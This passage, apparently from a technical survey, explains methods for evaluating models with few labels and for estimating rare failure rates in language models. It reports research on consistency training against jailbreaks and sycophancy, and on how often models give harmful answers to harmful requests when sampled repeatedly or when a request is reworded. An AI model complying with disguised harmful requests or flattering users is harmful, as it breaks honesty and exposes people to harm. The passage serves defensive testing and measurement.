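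In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied consistency training to several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each model, they collected 830 to 1,330 pairs of prompts in which the model refused a plain harmful request but answered a disguised version. They then trained the model, in one pass through the pairs, to respond to the disguised requests with its own refusals of the plain ones. On one test set, the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

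This training also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. Averaged over two test sets for each measure, this version complied with 5.7% of jailbreaks and answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. A version trained to match the model's internal activations instead of its words complied with 38.1% of jailbreaks and answered 88.3% of the harmless requests.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, found that training on stored answers can also damage other abilities, in one case lowering a model's score on a mathematics test by 28 points. They instead had the model write a new answer to the altered prompt at every training step, while a frozen copy that saw the plain prompt scored each word or word fragment. This lowered the average sycophancy rate from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on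 stored answers lowered it to 11.2%. It also largely avoided the loss of ability. The developer can't prepare the answers in advance, but both methods used a similar number of answers per prompt.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other parts of the network and to attacks spread over several messages. Irpan and colleagues point out that people still have to choose the prompts, design the alterations and filter out cases where the original response was bad. The sycophancy experiments also relied on questions with known answers, so that the user in the prompt could suggest a wrong answer.

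### Wrong guesses, irrelevant inputs and missing groups

Robust training works even when many of the guessed labels are wrong. Uesato and colleagues varied the error rate of the model that guessed labels for CIFAR-10 images, and found that robust accuracy barely changed as the error rate rose from 7% to 23%. At 48%, robust accuracy was still 6.3 points higher than with labelled images alone. A mislabelled image can still teach the model being trained to give the same answer to similar inputs, and with ten classes, a guess that is right half the time is far better than chance.

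Ordinary accuracy is more sensitive to wrong labels than stability is. When Uesato and colleagues trained ordinary models on guessed labels, each additional percentage point of wrong guesses reduced accuracy by about 0.8 points. A model can therefore become very stable and still be wrong. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could likewise make a language model consistently unsafe if it already responds badly to the plain prompts.

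Irrelevant inputs waste computation and can do harm. Carmon and colleagues proved that, in the Gaussian model, the total amount of unlabelled data needed grows as 1/α² when only a fraction α of it is relevant, so a pool that is half irrelevant has to be four times as large. They also mixed random web images into their 500,000 unlabelled images. Robust accuracy was about as good with 80% of the original images as with all of them. The gain was still noticeable with 50% but negligible with random images alone.

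Rare groups are a more serious problem, and we learn little about them from these experiments, which mainly report average accuracy. The inequality at the start also holds within each group. If the clinic's labelled scans include very few children, the guessing model will make more mistakes on children, and the final model will learn those mistakes as if they were correct. If the unlabelled pool contains no children, the final model also won't be trained to give stable answers on their scans.

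Filtering by confidence can make this worse, because it favours typical examples. Balancing the pool by guessed label does not fully solve the problem either. Carmon and colleagues selected equal numbers of images for each class, but many of the images labelled as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

Ghosh and colleagues ran a medical experiment with 852 labelled chest X-rays, half of them from patients with COVID-19, and a separate unlabelled collection in which 73% were positive. Using the whole unlabelled collection gave 58% robust accuracy, only slightly better than the 50% that a model would get by calling every X-ray positive.

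A developer can look for such problems by using some labels to check the guesses in each group. If 20 of 100 checked guesses for children are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 12% to 28%. That is precise enough to show that the clinic should buy more labels for children before relying on the guesses.

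## Measuring and certifying error with few labels

When the clinic checks 100 guessed labels, it uses a radiologist's time to measure a model instead of to train one. Random test cases give an unbiased measurement, but most of the labels go to easy cases that the model gets right. Developers can often get the same precision from fewer labels by choosing the test cases more carefully or by combining the labels with a model's predictions.

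### Neyman's rule for a test budget

Neyman's rule applies when the tester can sort cases into strata, groups defined before any labelling. The tester measures the error in each stratum and averages these errors, weighted by stratum size. If a stratum contains a share W of all cases, receives n labels, and has case results with standard deviation S, the variance of the estimate is the sum of W²S²/n over the strata. For a fixed total number of labels, the rule minimizes this variance by making the number in each stratum proportional to W × S. If a stratum's error rate is p, S is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when the model is wrong half the time.

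Suppose the clinic's model is confident on 80% of scans, with an error rate of 2%, and unsure on the other 20%, with an error rate of 30%. Its overall error rate is 7.6%. W × S is 0.112 for the confident stratum and 0.092 for the unsure one, so of 500 labels, 275 should go to the confident stratum and 225 to the unsure one. The standard error below is the typical size of the estimate's random error.

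| Plan | Confident scans | Unsure scans | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | about 400 | about 100 | 1.19 points |
| Strata in proportion to size | 400 | 100 | 1.07 points |
| Neyman's rule | 275 | 225 | 0.91 points |
| Even split | 250 | 250 | 0.92 points |

500 labels allocated by Neyman's rule are as informative as about 850 random ones. The even split does almost as well, and it doesn't require the error rates, which the clinic doesn't know when it makes the plan.

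### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, extended the idea from strata to individual cases. The tester has a pool of N unlabelled cases and can afford M labels. At each step, a formula gives every remaining case a probability of selection, which is higher if the model is likely to do badly on it. The selected cases are harder than average, so their plain average would overstate the model's loss (its error, or another penalty for bad answers). Active testing corrects this with importance sampling:

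estimated loss = (1/M) × the sum of v_m × loss_m,

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1).

Here q_m is the tester's probability of selecting the m-th case. Under random choice, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. With 1,000 cases and 100 labels, the first case selected gets a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be selected as under random choice, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely. The estimate is unbiased for any selection rule that gives every remaining case some chance of being selected, but a good rule makes it more precise.

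The ideal rule selects cases in proportion to their loss. Every loss divided by its selection probability would then be the same number, so one label would give the exact answer. The tester doesn't know the losses, so a second model, called a surrogate, estimates the probability of each possible label, and the tester calculates the expected loss from those probabilities.

The tested model can serve as its own surrogate, but then the cases it gets confidently wrong are very unlikely to be selected. When Kossen and colleagues trained a network on only 250 pictures of clothing, selecting test cases by the network's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than selecting them at random. A random forest, which takes much less compute, was the best surrogate they tried for that network because it made different mistakes.

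With networks trained on 50,000 images, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and the clothing images, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. These figures exclude the computation for the surrogates, each of which was a group of networks.

Rules for choosing training labels don't carry over to testing. Kossen and colleagues used a popular training rule to choose which test cases to label. The rule avoids cases whose labels are random, but those cases still add to the model's loss, so it did worse than simply choosing cases by the model's uncertainty.

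The later *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) drops the weights. It uses the labels to improve the surrogate, then averages the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool. This way, early labels don't keep poor weights that were chosen before the surrogate had learned much. But any remaining error in the surrogate goes directly into the estimate.

### Testing large language models

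Retraining a surrogate after every few labels is impractical when the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made three savings:

- They put a few randomly chosen labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and never updated it again.
- They used a surrogate with 7 billion parameters to test a model with 70 billion.
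- They selected cases by the surrogate's uncertainty alone, so the tested model had to answer only the selected cases. With a pool of 10,000 sentences and 400 labels, that is 400 answers instead of 10,000.

The tests used text classification and Llama 2 models from 2023, which are far weaker than current ones. With the first two savings, active testing reduced the squared estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random choice. Random choice would need about 47% more labels to match this, so the gain is much smaller than the fourfold saving on images in 2021. The third saving also worked well in the one combination of models tested. With these low-compute surrogates, the 2022 method of averaging predicted losses was usually much worse than reweighting.

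Active testing did badly in one case, where the 70-billion-parameter model was the surrogate for testing itself on film-review sentences. Wrong labels in the dataset caused this. Of the 45 sentences with the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled, and the problem disappeared when Berrada and colleagues removed the 136 highest-loss sentences. A good surrogate predicts that the model will be right on such sentences, so active testing rarely selects them, and when it does, their large loss gets a large weight.

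A tester who runs the procedure once also needs to know how far to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error by resampling the weighted losses from that one run. They report that their nominal 95% intervals for this error were right 88% of the time in one summary and, in another, about 94% of the time for most runs with at least 100 labels. The method has no theoretical guarantee, because each selection depends on the ones before it.

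The same approach can save computation when labels already exist. One published evaluation of 30 language models took almost 20,000 GPU hours. Choosing which labelled cases to run gave better estimates than a random subset did on three of four datasets, and about equally good ones on the fourth.

### Combining many predictions with a few labels

Often the goal is to measure something about the world, with a model as a cheap but imperfect assistant. Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of 10,000 headlines contain misinformation, and can pay people to check 500. A language model can label all 10,000, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-assisted inference starts with the model's average answer and uses the human labels to correct it:

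estimate = (1/n) × the sum of [f + (y − f) × ξ/π].

For each of the n headlines, f is the model's answer, y is the true label, π is the probability that the analyst buys the label, and ξ is 1 if she buys it and 0 otherwise. A labelled headline with π = 5% represents 20 headlines. The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give its variance as

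(1/n) × (Var(y) + the average of (y − f)² × (1/π − 1)).

If 30% of the headlines contain misinformation and the model is wrong on 10% of all headlines, the 500 randomly chosen labels give as precise an estimate as 995 would without a model.

A model that is right 90% of the time doesn't always help, though. If only 5% of headlines contained misinformation, the variance of y would be smaller than the model's average squared error, and 500 labels combined with the model's predictions would give an estimate only as precise as 244 labels alone. Analysts can guard against this with "power tuning", which multiplies the predictions by a factor between 0 and 1 that they estimate from the data. A factor of 0 removes the predictions from the estimate.

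The analyst can gain more by buying labels where the model is likely to be wrong, which is known as active inference. The variance is smallest when π, the probability of labeling an item, is proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on that item. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of 2,000 hard headlines and 2.5% of 8,000 easy ones. The best plan is then to label about 250 headlines from each set. The last column below shows how many randomly chosen labels would give the same precision without a model.

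| Plan for 500 labels | Hard headlines | Easy headlines | Standard error | Equivalent random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 400 | 2.05 points | 500 |
| Model, random labels | 100 | 400 | 1.45 points | 995 |
| Model, best plan | 250 | 250 | 1.18 points | 1,511 |
| Model, overconfident uncertainty | 476 | 24 | 2.68 points | 293 |
| Average of random and overconfident plans | 288 | 212 | 1.19 points | 1,478 |

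### When the model's uncertainty is wrong

In the fourth row of the table, the model is overconfident. Its predicted chance of error on easy headlines is 0.5%, a fifth of the true rate, and the analyst samples in proportion to that prediction. She therefore buys only 24 easy labels, each representing 336 headlines. One model error among them changes the estimate by 3.4 percentage points, and about 45% of such samples contain at least one. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is less precise than if she had ignored the model.

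Averaging the overconfident plan with random sampling removes almost all the damage, because every easy headline then has at least a 2.5% chance of selection. Li and colleagues developed a three-step rule for choosing how much random sampling to mix in.

1. Spend part of the budget on an initial set of labels, and use them to estimate how the model's squared error varies from case to case.
2. Consider a range of plans between the uncertainty-based plan and random sampling, all with the same expected number of labels.
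3. For each plan, calculate the variance in the worst case, assuming that the error estimates from step 1 are themselves wrong by up to a set total amount. Choose the plan with the smallest worst-case variance.

Step 3 uses the worst case because analysts often base the uncertainty plan on the same error estimates that the rule uses to compare plans. If the rule treated those estimates as exact, the uncertainty plan would always come out as ideal. The worst case assumes extra error where a plan collects few labels, so a larger allowance for mistakes in the estimates moves the choice towards random sampling. Li and colleagues set the allowance by cross-validation, testing different values on held-out parts of the initial labels.

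The robust rule was tested on a survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, on census data about age and income, and on three sets of texts for which GPT-4o had supplied labels and its confidence in them. On the survey, uncertainty-based sampling was much less precise than random sampling when there were few initial labels. The robust rule was never worse than either, and moved from random towards uncertainty-based sampling as the number of initial labels grew. On the texts, it was essentially never worse than either, and sometimes much better than both.

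The proof that the mixture is at least as good as both plans holds only for large samples and good error estimates. A badly chosen allowance can put the rule too close to random sampling or too far from it.

### Planning for the quantity of interest

In June 2026, *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* offered another protection against bad uncertainty scores. OPAL fits a smooth curve from score to labelling probability, rather than making the probability proportional to the score, and picks the curve with the lowest estimated variance. Cases with similar scores get similar probabilities, which makes the labelling plan less sensitive to errors in the scores.

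OPAL also adapts the labeling plan to the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. One of its tests uses 19,596 chest X-rays to compare how common an enlarged heart is in patients under and over 40. The comparison is an odds ratio, the odds of the condition in one group divided by the odds in the other. This ratio is imprecise if either group's rate is imprecise, and only 21% of the patients are under 40. By OPAL's variance formula, if the model's squared errors were equally large in both groups, each younger patient's X-ray should be about 7.4 times as likely to be labeled as an older patient's, which would give the younger group about two thirds of the labels.

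On these X-rays, OPAL's estimates were as precise as those from nearly three times as many random labels without a model. A harder test used tissue images from 932 breast cancer patients to compare how common one subtype is in Black and white women. The model missed many cases of the subtype, especially among Black patients. Sampling in proportion to uncertainty was about as precise as using no model, while OPAL was more precise. However, the baseline divided its labels between the groups by size, and the paper notes that a different division could have improved it.

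In a test on protein structures, OPAL's 90% confidence intervals sometimes contained the true value less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 500 labels.

### Direct labels or cheaper comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give the right answer. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, asked how to divide a budget between the two kinds of judgement. Two AI models each guess a value for every item, and an annotator can say which guess is closer, at a price of 1, or supply the true value, at a price of ρ.

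When the choice of items is random, the best plan includes some comparisons if

ρ > (e₁ − e₃)/(e₂ − e₃).

The quantity e₃ measures the information about the target that each item and its two guesses provide for free, e₂ adds the comparison, and e₁ adds the true value. If a true value adds 6 units of information and a comparison adds 1.5, comparisons are worth buying when a true value costs more than four times as much as a comparison.

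Comparisons can't entirely replace true values. Suppose the models rate a request's politeness at 18 and 20 on a 25-point scale. An annotator will say that 18 is closer whether the true score is 17 or 5, so no number of comparisons can reveal an error that both models share. Dong and colleagues proved that when true values contain information that the comparisons lack, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of true values approaches zero.

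Dong and colleagues tested the method on online requests, estimating how hedging words such as "maybe" relate to politeness. It gave shorter confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true scores, and the intervals still contained the true value about 90% of the time, as intended. The test favoured comparisons, however. They calculated the comparisons from the true scores, so the simulated annotators never made a mistake, and assumed that a true score cost 20 to 200 times as much as a comparison. The method also needed 1,000 fully labelled requests to plan the allocation, and the final estimate didn't use them.

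### Improving a system or certifying it

A hospital that adopts a general AI model can use its labels to adapt the model to local patients or to establish which of the model's answers it can accept without review. The two uses call for different labels. *Classification-risk-optimal label acquisition* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) shows that a label improves a classifier to the extent that it pins down the parameters that set the boundaries between classes. Labels for two equally uncertain cases can differ greatly in how well they do this. In tests on satellite data, however, the paper's rule for choosing labels did not consistently beat ordinary uncertainty sampling, and the differences shrank as the labeling budget grew.

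*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studied how to divide labels between the two uses. The researchers had five general-purpose models answer questions about medical images, and scored the confidence of each answer. Some of the scores came from a probe, a small network that uses the answering model's internal activations to estimate whether the answer is right. The hospital accepts answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

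The procedure certifies the error rate among accepted answers. With 95% confidence, that rate must be at most 20% on new questions of the same kind. The 20% limit is illustrative, not a clinical standard. The procedure tries 100 thresholds on labelled questions and calculates an upper bound on the error for each. To keep 95% confidence across all 100, it allows each bound only a 0.05% probability of failing. Among the thresholds whose bounds are at most 20%, it keeps the one that accepts the most answers. The certified coverage is the share of new answers that this threshold accepts.

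The upper bound is necessary. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues simply chose the most generous threshold with at most 20% error on the labelled questions, the error on new questions exceeded 20% in 14 of 36 cases. With the bound, this happened in 1 of 20 cases. Accepting every answer with a score of at least 0.8, which takes no labels, failed in 12 of 28.

A hospital can use all its labels to set the threshold for a probe trained on ordinary photographs, or it can train a new probe on half of them and set the threshold with the other half. With 1,000 labelled questions from SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans, the even split raised certified coverage for all five models together from 6.8% to 37.6%. The best score without local training, which used the models' uncertainty about each word, gave 11.3% coverage.

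This comparison counts each question once, although five models answered it, because the five answers to a hard question tend to be wrong together and so contain less information than answers to five separate questions. For one probe trained only on ordinary photographs, treating the answers as independent would have raised the certified coverage from 6.0% to 26.9%, but that certificate is invalid. On new questions, the threshold behind the 26.9% figure had an average error of 20.9%, above the limit.

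The even split isn't always better for a single model. With 500 SLAKE questions, using every label for the threshold certified 48.7% of one model's answers, while the even split certified 5.1%. A binomial calculation shows why small budgets can favour certification. To show that the error is below 20% with a 0.05% chance of being wrong, a hospital needs about

- 35 accepted answers if none is wrong,
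- 160 if 10% are wrong, and
- 670 if 15% are wrong.

Only accepted answers count towards certification. If the threshold accepts a third of all answers and 10% of those are wrong, the hospital needs about 480 labelled questions. With 500 labels, it can just certify the existing score, but if it uses half of them to train a new probe, the remaining 250 are too few. With 100 labels, the same split leaves 50 questions for certification, and the threshold would have to accept at least 35 of those answers with no mistakes among them. A new probe is also less reliable when it is trained on so few labels.

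The same numbers show why adaptation works better when the existing score is poor. If a new probe reduces the error among accepted answers from 15% to 10%, the certificate needs only a quarter as many labels, which more than makes up for using half of them to train the probe. If the error started above 20%, no number of labels could have certified it. On PATH-VQA, a set of questions about tissue images, using all the labels for the threshold certified nothing at any budget for the five models together, while the even split certified 11.4% with 2,500 labels. The even split was no worse at any budget in these combined results, so the advantage of certifying first applies to single models whose scores already separate right answers from wrong ones.

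A hospital may not know in advance which case it is in. It could try both methods and keep the better certificate, but the chance of an invalid certificate could then be as high as 10% instead of 5%. Running each method at 97.5% confidence would keep the total chance to at most 5%, but would require slightly more labels.

Some of what the new probes learned had little to do with the images. A classifier given only the text of each question recovered much of the improvement in ranking answers, presumably by learning which types of question the models tend to get right. But it certified less than half as much as the probes did on SLAKE, and nothing on the other two datasets.

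Neither method certified a 10% error limit for the five models together, and neither certified anything at 5%. By the same calculation, certifying a 1% limit would take about 760 accepted answers even if none were wrong. Certifying failure rates far below 1% requires other methods.

A certificate also covers only new cases that resemble the labelled ones. SLAKE has about 12 questions per image, and the 37.6% figure applies to new questions about the same collection of images. For questions about new images, the even split certified 30.6% and the threshold alone certified nothing. If the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients, it needs new labels to check that the certificate still holds.

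## Estimating rare failures with limited tests

A hospital needs hundreds of labels to certify an error rate of 1%, and some uses require a failure rate a thousand times lower. To verify a rate that low, testers need either an enormous number of tests or a way to find the cases where failures are likely.

### How many random tests it takes

Suppose a model passes all n independent tests chosen at random from its intended use. If its failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. The tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use the same bound for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the bound's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also applies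 within subgroups such as age bands.

Certifying a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 (five nines) therefore takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, while certifying 1 in 1,000 (three nines) takes about 3,000. In a million uses, a five-nines system fails 10 times and a three-nines system 1,000 times. If 1% of the 300,000 tests come from one group of users, they can only bound that group's failure rate at 1 in 1,000. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless car must cover before its developer can show that it rarely crashes.

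A good model can fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in a million, ten times better than the target, it has only a 74% chance of completing 300,000 tests without a failure. Allowing one failure raises its chance of passing to 92%, but requires about 474,000 tests. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) applies this kind of test to claims that an AI system cannot do something dangerous, and derives exact rules for a limited number of trials and a sequential version.

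Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than bounding it. When the failure rate p is small, the standard error with n tests is about √(p/n), so measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million tests. The relative error depends on the number of failures observed. Those tests would produce about 100 failures, which gives a relative error of 10%. Reducing it to 1% takes 10,000 failures, or a billion tests.

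At these rates, the judge that marks the answers must also be very accurate. If an automatic judge wrongly flags 1 good answer in 10,000, a million answers from a 99.999% reliable model will produce about 10 correct flags and 100 false ones. People can recheck the 110 flagged answers, but not the roughly one million that passed, so any failures the judge misses make the estimate too low.

### What concentration saves

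Testers can estimate rare failure rates much more precisely if failures cluster in a small, known part of the input space. Suppose a model fails on 1 input in 10,000, and the tester can identify the riskiest 1% of inputs. The table uses Neyman's rule to divide tests between that 1% and the rest.

| Share of failures in the riskiest 1% | Share of tests that go there | Saving over random tests |
|---|---|---|
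| 80% | 17% | 3.5 times |
| 95% | 30% | 9.8 times |
| 99% | 50% | 25 times |
| 100% | 100% | 101 times |

Measuring the failure rate to within 10% takes a million random tests. If 80% of the failures are in the risky region, it takes about 285,000 tests, and if 99% are, it takes about 39,000.

The saving is modest in the first row because the other 20% of failures are scattered over 99% of the inputs, where the tester has to search almost at random. If a known region holds a share c of the failures, the saving cannot exceed a factor of about 1/(1 − c), however small the region is. This limit is 5 when c is 80% and 100 when c is 99%. The table also assumes the tester already knows the failure rate in each part, which is rarely true.

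### Learning where failures occur

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to find such regions automatically. It varies the names and numbers in nine templates for school arithmetic problems, which gives about 100,000 problems per template. Three small language models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) answered every problem several times, and a problem counted as a failure if the model's majority vote was wrong or tied. Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong.

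Those failures were highly concentrated. On a template about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one fraction was 2/7. In one answer, it gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The other two models each had a template on which one value accounted for more than 80% of the failures.

Importance sampling, which active testing also uses, can exploit this pattern. The tester draws problems from a "proposal", a distribution that favours likely failures, and reweights the results. If the proposal makes a problem 20 times as likely to be drawn, a failure on it counts as one twentieth of a failure.

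Kim and colleagues learn the proposal with the cross-entropy method, which statisticians developed in the 1990s for simulating rare events:

1. Start with every value of every name and number equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems, run the model on them, and keep the failures with their weights.
3. For each name or number, calculate what share of the weighted failures has each value.
4. Move the drawing probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares, and go back to step 2. Stop after ten rounds.

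Suppose a fraction can take 20 equally likely values, so 2/7 starts with a probability of 5%. If 82% of the failures involve 2/7, its probability rises to 12.7% after one round and about 55% after ten. For the final estimate, the tester mixes the proposal with ordinary random sampling, a precaution called defensive sampling. If 10% of the draws are ordinary, no failure can have a weight above 10.

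With a vote among 16 answers and 10% ordinary draws, the savings on Gemini's four templates were 1, 5, 11 and 156 times. The template with no saving had a failure rate of 2.6%, and its failures were spread fairly evenly. On the template with the largest saving, the failures clustered on more than one number at once, and Gemini repeatedly got the product 35 × 43 wrong. The saving on that template fell to 2.8 times with a vote among eight answers and 1.1 times with four, because random slips then made up more of the failures. For gpt-oss-20b on the juggling template, the saving was at most 5.4 times, close to the limit of 5.6 for a known region that holds 82% of the failures.

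These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Kim and colleagues report the best result over many batch sizes, but a tester would not know in advance which size works best. They also measure the reduction in testing by the number of problems rather than answers, and a vote among 16 answers still requires 16 answers per problem. The proposal also treats each name and number separately, so if a model fails only on 35 × 43 and 12 × 17, the proposal will also waste tests on 35 × 17 and 12 × 43.

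Most of the failure rates Kim and colleagues could measure were well above the 1 in 100,000 that five-nines reliability allows. On one template, with a vote among 16, the three models failed on 2.5, 3.3 and 6.1 problems in 10,000. All three would score above 99.9% on an ordinary benchmark, yet the worst failed 2.4 times as often as the best. Where a model had no failures in a million draws, they used a simple count instead, which gives an upper limit of 5.3 failures in a million with 99% confidence.

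### Rare outputs for a given prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce thousands of acceptable answers and then a bad one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

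Angell and colleagues propose sampling from an altered version of the model that produces the unwanted answers more often. Each such answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This ratio is a product over all the words, so small differences build up. If the altered model gives each of 50 words 10% less probability than the original does, the answer's weight is 194. To limit this, they mix the two models' word probabilities and switch back to the original model partway through the answer.

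They report matching the results of random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 samples are enough to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures because the reference values came from only 10,000 random samples. When the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, that many samples have a 37% chance of containing no failures, and the comparison left out any request where this happened.

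An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to the failure rate of a similar one. When Angell and colleagues reworded the requests without changing their meaning, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. They therefore estimate the rate for many prompts and use the results to predict the highest failure rate among new ones. If 1 prompt in 1,000 has a failure rate above some level, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will too.

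Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied much rarer events. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original's word probabilities. Most of their events were harmless and easy to check, such as whether a particular word appears in the next 10 to 50 tokens (words or word fragments). For these, they calculated precise reference values by adding up the model's probability for the word at each step, whether or not the model generated it. The 319 events had probabilities as low as 1 in a billion.

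The table shows the results for events in which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, writes three given words in order within ten tokens. Each sample count is the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Probability of the event | Random samples | Samples from the proposal | Saving in samples | Saving including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 12 times | 0.02 times |
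| 1.0 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 113 times | 0.4 times |
| 3.0 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 388 times | 1.4 times |
| 5.8 in a million | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020 times | 7.6 times |
| 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |

The second column restates the 3/n rule, because a tester needs about 3/p random samples for a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once. The last column shows that training a proposal saves computing time only for very rare events. At 1 in 10,000, it takes more than twice as much computing time as random sampling. For single words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the average saving, including training, was more than 800-fold. Savings in samples were generally smaller on the larger of the two models tested, which has 2.6 billion parameters and is very small by current standards.

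Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid altered models altogether. Their method samples only from the original model but moves effort towards promising partial outputs:

1. Start many outputs, and give them equal weights that add up to 1.
2. Let the model extend each output by a few tokens.
3. Group the partial outputs by how likely they seem to lead to the event.
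4. Copy or delete outputs at random until every group has about the same number, and share each group's total weight equally among its members. Go back to step 2 until the outputs are complete.
5. Add up the weights of the finished outputs in which the event occurred.

Suppose 5 of 100 partial outputs look promising. After step 4, there are 50 promising outputs with a weight of 0.001 each and 50 others with a weight of 0.019 each. There are now ten times as many promising outputs, but their total weight is still 5%. The final estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester forms the groups.

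The method's precision depends heavily on how partial stories are grouped. Liu and colleagues tested it on toxic stories from a small model, which occur with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. The best versions grouped partial stories by the model's internal representations at first and by a toxicity score later, and were about twice as efficient as random sampling. Grouping by the score alone was less than half as efficient as random sampling, and grouping at random was worse still. Even in the best version, the typical error of a single run was larger than the probability itself.

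The method usually avoids estimates of zero. With the same budget of 14,336 samples, random sampling would find no toxic story in 84% of runs, while the three versions with the best groups returned zero in 3% to 9%. Liu and colleagues also ran the method of Angell and colleagues on this prompt. Its estimates varied more between runs, and by the same formula it was about 0.6 times as efficient as random sampling. The savings from reweighted proposals therefore depend heavily on how well the proposal suits the event.

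### Failures that the proposal never reaches

The main danger of reweighted proposals is under-coverage, where the proposal gives some failures much less probability than it should. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, A with probability 6 in 100,000 and B with probability 4 in 100,000, for a total of 1 in 10,000. A proposal makes A 1,000 times more likely and B 100 times less likely.

A tester who draws 1,000 samples will see about 60 failures by route A, each with a weight of 0.001. This gives an estimate of 6 in 100,000, with an apparent 95% confidence interval of about 4.5 to 7.5 in 100,000. The estimate is 40% too low, and the interval excludes the true rate. About one run in 2,500 will include a failure by route B, which has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to 10%. The estimates are right on average only because these rare, very high results balance all the low ones.

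Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If the proposal fails with probability r and the tester draws N samples, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term is large when the proposal produces too few failures. In the second term, χ² measures how much the mix of failures under the proposal differs from the true mix. In the example, r is 6% and χ² is about 24,000, so the true standard error is 20 times the failure rate. The standard error estimated from the 60 observed failures is only about an eighth of the estimated failure rate, because all 60 came by route A and had equal weights.

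The weights in a sample therefore cannot be used to detect a route to the failure that the sample does not contain. Yang and colleagues monitor the weights during training but stress that this cannot certify coverage. They recommend a broad training signal that favours everything that might lead to the failure. A signal that is too broad wastes samples on harmless outputs, while one that is too narrow can push the proposal away from some failures, and the penalty for moving away from the original model cannot bring them back.

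Changing the definition of a failure can cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues ran each method on stories with very high toxicity scores, then lowered the threshold and reused the samples. At the lowest threshold, both proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposals favoured only the most extreme stories. Weighted ensembles that used the model's internal representations were within about 2% of the reference.

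Defensive sampling only partly solves this problem. If 10% of the draws in the example come from the original model, a failure by route B has a weight of about 9 instead of 100, but a run of 1,000 samples still has less than a 1% chance of containing one. For a 95% chance of seeing route B, the tester needs about 75,000 draws from the original model, again by the 3/n rule. Importance sampling can measure known kinds of failure with few tests, but ruling out unknown kinds takes as many random tests as before.

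### Scoring the estimates

Researchers comparing these methods also have to decide which errors matter most. Squared relative error is a poor choice, because a method that always returns zero gets a score of 1, while an estimate ten times too high gets 81. Yang and colleagues instead report the error, in powers of ten, that 95% of runs stay within. An estimate of zero then has infinite error, but the usual tolerance of a factor of ten is so loose that a proposal could miss a route that accounts for 80% of all failures and still pass.

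Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that lets the tester choose how heavily to penalise estimates that are too low. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

q^(α−2) × the integral from q to p of (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt.

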